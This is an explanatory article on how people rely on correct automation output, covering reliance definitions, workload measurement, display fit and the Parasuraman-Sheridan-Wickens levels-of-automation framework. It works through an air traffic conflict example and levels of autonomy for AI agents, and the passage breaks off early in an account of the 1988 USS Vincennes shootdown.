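# Reliance and mental workload when automation is correct but presents its information in the wrong form

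## Background: how people can misuse correct information from a machine

Automation is the use of a machine, usually a computer, to do something a person used to do. Examples include autopilots, collision alarms, and chatbots that answer nurses' questions about doses. A person usually still makes the decision or can overrule the machine, so the outcome depends on how that person responds to what the machine provides. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this reliance.

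Much of the research on automation concerns machines that fail, such as when a sensor breaks and nobody notices that the display is wrong. But people can also have trouble with correct output. They may ignore it, or take it as the answer to a question it does not address. They may stop checking a source that is correct now but could be wrong later. Or they may use the output properly but spend attention on it that they needed elsewhere, because the numbers came in a unit or order that did not suit the decision.

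### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard vocabulary in their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. They define use as the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as its common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and if it is rare enough, most alarms will be false even with a good sensor.

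Their fourth term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on operators, who are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley had in mind the choice of which functions to automate, but designers also choose how to display the results, and an operator can rarely change the display.

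Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. To illustrate disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefit.

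According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the ship's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and had switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. Its screen showed this in small abbreviations, but none of the watch officers acted on them. The accident therefore involved both misuse, because the officers relied on a wrong position, and disuse, because they did not act on the correct abbreviations.

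### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers long studied two kinds of misuse, complacency and automation bias, separately. In complacency, a person watches an automated task less closely than it requires and so misses failures that someone working by hand would have caught. In automation bias, a person uses the machine's advice in place of their own search for evidence. This can cause errors of omission, where the person does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice.

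Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. They explained both problems mainly by attention and treated them as overlapping results of the same process.

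Experiments distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the machine fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people work with an aid that functioned correctly many times before its first failure. Some failures consisted of wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, and others of missing advice, which exposes complacency. The failure reveals a habit that people acquired earlier, during the long run of correct outputs.

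A missed failure does not necessarily prove complacency, because an operator can look at the automated task as often as they should and still miss the event. Telling such an operator from a careless one requires a standard for how often to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a way to compute this standard for an ideal operator of a flight simulation and measure how far people's actual pattern of looking falls short of it. The optimum was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. In data from earlier experiments, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable fell further short of the optimum.

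### Two definitions of overreliance

Under the most common definition of overreliance, people cannot overrely on correct output. *The Decision to Verify (2026)*, a study of people who search for information with chatbots, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, both define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Under these definitions, the only possible mistake with correct advice is to reject it.

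Other researchers judge overreliance by the person's conduct, regardless of the outcome. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use both definitions in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They describe overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately, but when they counted cases among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, they looked for people who had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. By that wording, a person can overrely on a correct output. Few such cases will have reached the database, because people report incidents when something has gone wrong.

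Fok and Weld (2023) noted in *In Search of Verifiability* that the term "appropriate reliance" had become overloaded, and they proposed two replacements. In their diagram, outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the recommendation was correct, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether one should have expected the AI to do better or worse than the person. Strategy-graded reliance is a slightly different test from adequate verification, but both can be applied before anyone knows the answer.

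Suppose that a program reads 100 scans and gets 99 right, and that a radiologist signs all 100 reports without looking at a scan. Judged by outcome, she relied appropriately 99 times and overrelied once, although she did the same thing every time. Whether she was right to sign without looking depends on how good she had reason to think the program was on scans of that kind, and on how the time for a second look compares with the harm of a missed tumour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes the related point that users who accept everything from a very accurate system will perform well, but they are complying with the system and have not shown that they can tell good advice from bad.

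A large advantage of grading by outcome is that anyone with an answer key can do it. *From Process to Evidence (2026)*, which deals with lawyers' use of AI, grades by outcome using two rates for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. But it also derives a rule about conduct from lawyers' legal duties, which is that they must verify output in proportion to the task and the tool. Following this rule requires the lawyer to know where the tool is strong and where it is weak. Grading by conduct always needs a standard of this kind, and outside a simulation the standard is usually a matter of judgement, which is probably why experimenters prefer to grade by outcome.

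People can also misuse correct output by taking it to answer a different question, and grading reliance by outcome handles this error badly. For example, a laboratory may correctly state that its test detects 80 percent of cancers. If a doctor then tells a patient with a positive result that she has an 80 percent chance of cancer, the doctor has accepted a correct figure but drawn a wrong conclusion from it, and the estimate is far too high if the disease is rare. A broader definition that covers such cases is that appropriate reliance means using a machine's output as much as its accuracy and its relevance to the decision warrant, and no more.

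| What the person does with a correct output | Graded by outcome | Graded by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it as far as the stakes warrant, then uses it | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Uses it with less checking than the stakes warrant | Appropriate | Overreliance, harmless this time |
| Takes it to answer a different question | Unclear: right output, wrong conclusion | Overreliance |
| Ignores or rejects it | Underuse | Underuse, unless there was good reason for doubt |
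| Converts it into a usable form, then uses it | Appropriate | Appropriate, at a cost in workload |

The person in the last row makes no mistake, so an experimenter who counts only right and wrong decisions will not notice that anything happened.

### Mental workload and how researchers measure it

Mental workload, or cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. (Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment.) Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, describe a general consensus that good performance depends on optimising workload, which means balancing the task's demands against the person's resources. The best workload is not always the lowest, because people with too little to do may stop paying attention.

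The most widely used measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The person then sees the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the score is the weighted average:

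workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) / 15

If someone rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, it adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the total. Many researchers skip the pairs and use the plain average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX.

The secondary-task method measures workload without relying, as a questionnaire does, on what people notice about themselves and remember afterwards. The experimenter gives people a second, less important task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and asks them to do it only with the attention left over from the main task. If an operator makes equally good decisions with two displays but responds to the tone in half a second with one and a full second with the other, the display with the slower responses is using more mental capacity, which the decisions alone do not reveal. However, the second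 task can disturb the main one, and response times to a tone may not reflect a load that is mostly visual. Questionnaires and secondary tasks sometimes give different results, so it helps to know which was used when interpreting a claim that a display "reduced workload".

Neither method shows where the load comes from. The psychologist John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory from the late 1980s to explain why some teaching materials work badly, distinguished intrinsic from extraneous load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, mainly from the number of elements that a person must keep in mind together because they affect one another. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. If the explanation of a geometry diagram is printed on the facing page, students must hold half of the problem in memory while they look for the other half, although the geometry is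 no harder. Both kinds of load use the same working memory, so poor presentation may do no harm in an easy task but a good deal in a hard one.

A total NASA-TLX score combines the workload from the task with the workload from how the information is presented. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the task and the information the same and change only the presentation. Any difference in workload is then due to the presentation.

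### Mismatched form

Even when the content stays the same, its form can affect how easily people use it. In a long literature comparing graphs with tables, some experimenters found graphs better and others tables. Iris Vessey argued in *Cognitive Fit* (1991) that the better format depends on the question people have to answer. Graphs show relations, such as trends, at a glance, while tables give exact values. A graph suits a fleet manager who wants to know whether fuel consumption is accelerating, and a table suits one who must bill a customer for Tuesday's fuel. When the format does not match the question, the person must first convert the information, by plotting the table mentally or reading a value off a curve, which takes time and introduces errors.

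Under Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell's 1995 proximity compatibility principle, a display should bring sources of information together, through position, a common colour or a single shape, if the task requires a person to combine them. If the task requires attention to one source alone, closeness gets in the way. For example, a reactor operator judging whether the coolant is about to boil needs both its temperature and its pressure, because the boiling point depends on pressure. With two accurate gauges at opposite ends of a panel, the operator has to look up the boiling point and make the comparison. With a single dot on a graph, next to the boiling curve, the operator has almost nothing left to do. A technician calibrating the thermometer needs only the temperature, so the plain gauge is better than the graph.

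Vessey's theory and the proximity principle both treat fit as a relation between a display and a decision, so nobody can call a display good or bad without saying what it is for. Mismatched form, or misaligned form, is correct content whose unit, layout, timing, amount or wording does not fit the decision the person must make. Neither phrase is a settled technical term, and the relevant experiments appear under other headings, such as display design, alarms or explainable AI. Both accounts cover layout much better than timing or wording, so applying them to timing or wording is an extension, though a reasonable one.

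Form also affects how hard an output is to check. Fok and Weld describe an imaginary AI that answers whether a maze has a way through. If it says only "yes", a person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can check the answer within seconds by following it. Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show which features of the case most influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a review that the AI classed as fake. Such an explanation may accurately describe how the AI reached its answer, but the person still needs to know whether the answer is right.

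Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental results on explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but it isn't a test of the theory, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or not after the results were published, and the tasks differed along with the explanations. For example, people can check a path through a maze, but they can't check on the spot whether a defendant will reoffend.

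### The same test result as percentages and as counts

A cleaner comparison, with one task and one set of facts in two forms, comes from research on medical tests. Of women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1 percent have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 percent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6 percent chance. What is the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

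(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percent. Few people get there. David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 of 100 physicians, faced with nearly the same figures, put the probability at around 75 percent. They had apparently taken the chance of a positive test given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive test.

The same facts can be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 8 percent. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. Every number refers to part of the same group of 1,000, so the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, and the reader doesn't need to multiply by its rate. "96 out of every 1,000 healthy women" would not help in the same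 way, because it is only a percentage written differently.

In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this type, using both percentages and natural frequencies. Without training in either form, the students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases with percentages and 46 percent with natural frequencies.

Later work found the same effect, but a smaller one. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 226 estimates from 35 articles and found average success rates of about 4 percent with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. The results varied considerably with study methods, such as whether the same people saw both formats, which may partly explain why the original figures were higher. Researchers still disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and his supporters argue that human minds are adapted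 to counting events as they occur. Critics argue that counts help because they make it clear that one group is part of another. In their view, a good diagram can do the same for percentages, which gives designers more options.

These experiments scored answers but did not measure workload, so it is an inference that people do worse with percentages because percentages add extraneous load. The inference is natural, since counts require one addition and one division, while percentages require several multiplications whose results the reader must hold in mind. Even so, about three quarters of the people given counts still got the answer wrong. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss investigated why in 2018 and found that many participants had first turned the counts back into probabilities, which left them with the harder calculation.

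## The Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens framework, applied to an air traffic conflict

A person writing out the mammogram problem chooses how much of the reasoning to leave to the reader, and could simply print the answer, "8 percent". Designers of automated systems make the same choice with more at stake, because a computer can stop after collecting the data, or go on to interpret them, recommend an action and carry it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which of these functions to automate, and how far.

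### Four types of automation and ten levels

The four types follow the steps a person takes between noticing something and acting on it. Information acquisition means collecting and sorting data, as when a radar system follows each aircraft and labels it with its altitude. Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in ten minutes. Decision and action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it. One system can automate each type to a different degree. For example, a photocopier that sorts and staples automates much of the action but makes almost no decisions.

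Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Chooses and acts |
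| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Vetoes it or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
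| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it | Sees whatever the program reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The steps on this scale are unequal. If the person does nothing, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9 the computer always acts alone, and the levels differ only in whether it reports what it did.

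Parasuraman and colleagues gave examples of lower and higher levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but no numbered list. Highlighting the important items on a screen is a lower level of acquisition than filtering, which hides everything else. Extrapolating one aircraft's path is a lower level of analysis than combining several measurements into a single value.

### The design procedure

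The designer picks a provisional level for each of the four types and asks how it would affect the people who work with the system. Parasuraman and his co-authors name four such effects, which they call the primary criteria. The first is mental workload. Automation usually lowers it, but a pilot who has to type a new route into a flight computer during a busy descent may have more to do than without the computer. The second is situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. It can suffer because people are less aware of changes they didn't make themselves. The other two are complacency and the loss of skill in people who no longer practise a task by hand.

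If tests show that controllers lose track of the traffic whenever the computer does more than suggest a solution, level 4 is the upper limit for that decision. If controllers who work out every solution by hand become overloaded at rush hour, the lower limit is above level 1. The designer then applies secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens define risk as the severity of an error's consequences multiplied by the error's probability. If the chosen level does poorly on any criterion, the designer chooses another. The procedure has no formula for trading awareness against workload, so two careful designers could follow it and end up with different systems.

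Their own recommendations for air traffic control drew on a 1998 US National Research Council report that Wickens and Parasuraman had helped to edit. They favoured high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the automation was reliable. For decisions, they favoured high levels only where the risk was low. Where the risk was high, the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred solution, which is level 4. If designers nevertheless automated a risky decision, a person should still have to do part of the action, to give someone a last chance to review the decision before it takes effect.

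Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a person to respond. When instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core automatically, because an operator might not act fast enough.

### One conflict, shown in four ways

Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is flying east, 80 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, and aircraft B is flying north, 84 nautical miles from it. En-route radar controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

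The computer needs the position of A relative to B, r, and the velocity of A relative to B, v. Written as (east, north), these are

r = (−80, 84) miles and v = (8, −8) miles per minute

The aircraft are closest at the time

t = −(r · v) / (v · v) = 1,312 / 128 = 10.25 minutes

and the distance between them is then

|r + tv| = |(2, 2)| ≈ 2.8 miles

If nobody intervenes, the two aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart in about ten minutes, which is too close. We assume this prediction is correct, but a designer can still present it to the controller at several stages of completion.

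| What the controller sees | What the computer has done | What the controller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tracks: two moving symbols, each with a height and a speed | Acquired the information (its prediction stays hidden) | Notice the pair, project both paths, judge the gap, choose a solution, give the instruction |
| Marked conflict: both symbols in red, with "2.8 miles, 10 min" | Acquired and analysed it | Work out which aircraft passes in front, choose a solution, give the instruction |
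| Ranked list of three manoeuvres | Also narrowed the choice (level 3) | Compare the three with whatever the computer does not know, choose one, give the instruction |
| Automatic instruction to B, then a notice to the controller | Also chosen and acted (level 7) | Notice that B has turned, revise any plans for B, intervene if the turn causes trouble |

With raw tracks, most of the effort may go into finding the conflicting pair. Fifteen aircraft make 105 possible pairs. A practised controller dismisses most of them at a glance because the aircraft are at different heights, but she has to repeat the search as the traffic moves, using the same attention she needs for talking to pilots.

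When the computer marks the conflict, the controller no longer has to search for it or do the arithmetic. But she may grow complacent and stop looking for pairs of aircraft that the computer has not marked. In this case the computer is right, so the question is how quickly she can get from two red symbols to a safe instruction.

The ranked list might read: turn B five degrees left, which gives a gap of 7.9 miles; slow B by 30 knots, which gives 6.6 miles; send B down to 34,000 feet. All three restore the separation, but the computer has ranked them by, say, the delay they cause, and it has no information about the thunderstorm that a pilot has just reported to the west of B's route. If the controller assumes the first option is the best overall, she mistakes a correct ranking by delay for a ranking that takes everything into account. To use the list well, she has to know how the computer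 ranked it and still consider the weather herself.

With the automatic instruction, the computer sends the turn to B's cockpit as a text message and then informs the controller. She has almost no work to do on this conflict, but she may have more to do a few minutes later if she had been planning to clear B for a climb and finds it is not where she expected.

A conflict between airliners is among the riskiest situations in air traffic control, so under the framework's 2000 recommendations the computer may mark the conflict and suggest a solution, but the controller should decide. The exception for emergencies does not apply when the controller has ten minutes to act. It does apply in about the last half minute before a collision, when a system on board called TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

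On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, and within seconds their collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb. They followed the controller's instruction. The other aircraft, a cargo Boeing 757, was descending on the advice of its own TCAS, and the collision killed 71 people. Both TCAS units had given correct and compatible advice, but the controller's screen did not show it. The framework's ten levels of automation describe one computer and one person, so they do not cover a second person, here the controller, who needs the same information and does not get it.

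### Differences in form within a type and level

Two designs can mark the same conflict in different ways. One adds a line to a table at the edge of the screen: "A–B, 2.8 miles, 10 min". The other draws both aircraft on the map at the positions they will have when they are closest, with A just past the crossing point and B just short of it. In the framework's terms the two designs are identical, because both automate the same analysis to the same level.

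The drawing is more useful than the table for deciding which way to turn B. Turning B five degrees to the left takes it behind A and widens the gap to 7.9 miles, while turning it five degrees to the right narrows the gap to 2.2 miles. The figure of 2.8 miles is correct but doesn't show which way to turn, so a controller with the table has to work out from the tracks which aircraft will reach the crossing first. The drawing shows that at once. The table is better for deciding which of six conflicts to deal with first, because she can sort it by time.

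The framework also does not distinguish alerts by timing or quantity. The same type and level of automation can give an alert twenty minutes before a conflict or two minutes before, and can give one alert an hour or forty. The difference in quantity matters a great deal in the field data on conflict alerts. The framework does distinguish describing a situation from recommending an action, as in experiments with status and command displays, because recommending an action moves the automation from analysis to decision.

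Parasuraman and his co-authors considered some aspects of displays. Their distinction between highlighting and filtering concerns how much a person sees, and they count merging several values into one as a higher level of analysis, which comes close to Wickens and Carswell's proximity principle. But they treat these as amounts of automation, and a scale of amounts does not measure whether a table or a map suits the decision.

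Two later works make a related criticism of the whole field. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation performs as designed and an unsafe event still follows. Its examples are autopilots whose state the crew did not fully understand. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, write that function allocation models may describe a system's design but do not show how that design affects people's behaviour.

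### Experiments on the predicted trade-off

The primary criteria imply a trade-off. The more the computer does, the better people should perform and the less effort they should need while it works, but they will know less about the situation and cope worse when it stops working. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey checked the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. By a higher degree they meant a higher level, a later type, or both. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so they worked with ranks. They put the conditions of each experiment in order from least to most automated, put the results in order too, with ties where a difference was not statistically significant, and computed Kendall's tau.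 Leaving aside a correction for ties, this is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. For routine performance, with the automation working, it averaged 0.51 over 16 experiments, so more automation generally meant better results. For performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to take over by hand, it averaged −0.34 over nine experiments. For situation awareness, it averaged −0.29 over 11 experiments, of which five found a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

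The effect on workload was weaker than people usually suppose. The average for people's own ratings of workload was −0.24 over twelve experiments, just short of statistical significance. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, four found no effect, and two found that it raised workload considerably. In eight experiments with a secondary task, people did somewhat better on that task, on average, with more automation, but five showed no relation. Handing over more of a task therefore may not free attention, even when the automation works.

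The most quoted finding concerns the six experiments whose conditions crossed the line between analysing information and choosing an action. In these, the benefit in routine work was larger, at 0.68, and the harm after a breakdown was much larger, at −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that if recovery from breakdowns matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This agrees with the framework's advice in 2000 that automation should stop at a suggestion. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, because the others did not report how people coped after a breakdown.

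They also looked at whether clearer displays of the automation's state reduced the trade-off, and found no relation. They were reluctant to conclude anything from this, because a relation could easily go unnoticed among 18 experiments that differed in many other ways. The meta-analysis therefore leaves open whether the form of the information affects the trade-off.

The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and the other times with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. A valve failed in each scenario. More automation did not reduce workload or make the crews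 worse at handling the failure. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with several objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The experiment did not show what happens when the aid itself breaks down, because the failure was in a valve and not in the procedure system. Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to detect a difference. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings did show more trouble with being "out of the loop" at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

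The remaining objection was to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The usual method, developed by the psychologist Mica Endsley, is to freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask about current values.

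Endsley accepted four of the five objections. She rejected the first, arguing that a fault in the underlying equipment resembles many real automation failures. She added that every scenario involved a faulty valve, so the crews can hardly have been surprised after the first scenario, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them.

For a reader interested in correct automation, the first objection is almost a point in the experiment's favour, because the procedure system worked and the fault was in the plant. The crews managed equally well however much the system helped them. With eight crews, this is weak evidence that the amount of help makes no difference, but it comes from a situation in which the automation was correct.

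Other studies of control rooms do not settle the dispute. Tao compared nuclear emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a computer-based system. The highest level of automation improved performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload in railway signalling fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as in normal running. They considered this a strong case for automation, though they thought that a middle level might give much of the benefit at lower cost. The gain in routine performance is the best supported finding. How much awareness professionals lose is still unclear, and probably depends on what else they have to do at the time.

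### The dispute over levels of automation

Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the framework itself in a 2002 article, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", and refers to the lists of human and machine strengths that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951. Dekker and Woods argued that anyone who divides a task between person and computer assumes the computer can take over one step without changing the others. In practice, they said, the new machine changes the work and creates new tasks. They wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together, and they thought a list of levels distracted from that question.

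The air traffic example supports them to some extent, because a controller with a ranked list has to work out what the computer took into account, which no controller had to do before.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their method. They also defended workload, situation awareness and trust as measurable concepts supported by a large body of research. The charge that they thought of automation as simple substitution is weak, because the abstract of their 2000 paper already states that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination. But Dekker and Woods are still right that the 2000 paper's procedure offers little help in foreseeing what the new work will be, since it finds such changes by testing a design after someone has chosen it.

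The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Department of Defense, recommended in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its members thought that levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also objected that a single level cannot describe a vehicle that flies itself to an area, requests guidance there and changes how it operates several times in one mission.

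Endsley, who had been chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels in 2018. She argued that designers have to decide who does what at each moment, and that stating that decision as a level lets others examine and test it. A system can change levels during a mission. This is a fair defence of levels as descriptions of a particular function at a particular time. It doesn't help a purchasing officer who asks what level a drone is, which is the kind of use the Board was largely worried about.

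In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raised a different objection, that on a scale like Sheridan and Verplank's, every gain in automation is a loss of human control. He proposed rating automation and human control separately, so that a design can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject, previews the result and can override the settings. Shneiderman argued that designers who believe in a single scale will not look for such designs.

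The four types already address part of Shneiderman's criticism. A computer can do all the analysis while a person makes the whole decision, as in the marked conflict, which combines a good deal of automation with full human control. His criticism applies more to people who cite the ten levels without the four types, which is common. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than he had expected. The types do not cover the added control that comes from a better interface at the same level, such as a preview of how B's turn would affect the rest of the traffic.

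David Kaber, who had developed a scheme of levels of automation with Endsley, wanted to keep the idea of levels, but he worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that the frameworks assumed too much about how people would behave. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

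Jamieson and Skraaning went further than Kaber. They think complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, and that nobody can deduce from laboratory experiments how people will perform in a plant. They would rather study particular workplaces and draw design principles from what they find. This approach is reasonable but expensive, and a designer who needs an answer this year will still want some prediction to start from. The ranking of conditions by Onnasch and her co-authors gives the direction of the predicted effect, but not its size.

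### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

The idea of levels returned in 2025 with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or changing software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver only agrees to important steps, and an observer can watch the agent and switch it off. The paper stresses that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy.

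Margaret Mitchell and colleagues used levels for a different purpose in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also from 2025. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a system that writes and runs its own code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

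Both scales resemble the ten levels of 1978 more than the framework of 2000, because they give the whole agent a single rating. An agent might search and summarise a company's files without supervision, but ask before sending any message. Under Feng's scheme, its user is an approver. Under the 2000 framework's four types, the user takes part in the decision but not in choosing what to read or how to summarise it. An omission at either of those earlier steps could make the approval worthless.

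Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI tools meant to support a decision often unintentionally automate the person's analysis, and that the decision-maker may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. In terms of the Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens framework, the designer of such a tool believed that it stopped at a low level of decision automation and overlooked its high level of analysis automation.

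Agents also make the boundaries between the types harder to draw. Schrills and Franke say that AI extends the older research on automation rather than invalidating it, but they describe a writing assistant that searches the internet before it answers. The assistant has to judge when it has searched enough, so the acquisition step includes both analysis and a decision. They model person and machine as sharing a control loop with three parts: an input (what the situation is), a reference (what it should be) and an output (what to do about the difference). A designer can then check whether person and machine fit together in each part. In emergency care, for instance, an algorithm may predict from health records what a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more. The forecast can then be too low even if it follows correctly from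 the records.

Schrills and Franke call their model a conceptual framework that nobody has yet validated, so it is too early to say whether it predicts behaviour better than levels do. It does help the designer ask whether the machine's output suits what the person has to do with it, which a level doesn't specify. For example, an agent that requests approval to "update 214 records" and an agent that lists the three records whose values would change by more than half are both at the approver level, but only the second gives the approver something to check in the few seconds most people will spend.

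## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data and a wrong picture of the aircraft

On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers had less than a minute to decide whether his ship, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, should fire at an approaching aircraft. His crew had told him it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing on its regular route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser's two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

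The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles, measured the airliner's altitude and speed correctly throughout. It recorded these measurements on tape, so investigators could compare them with what the crew remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, sets out both records minute by minute.

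### The airliner's seven-minute flight

The airliner took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, from an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Four minutes earlier, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had opened fire on Iranian gunboats, and Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the engagement. Rogers and his officers also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors.

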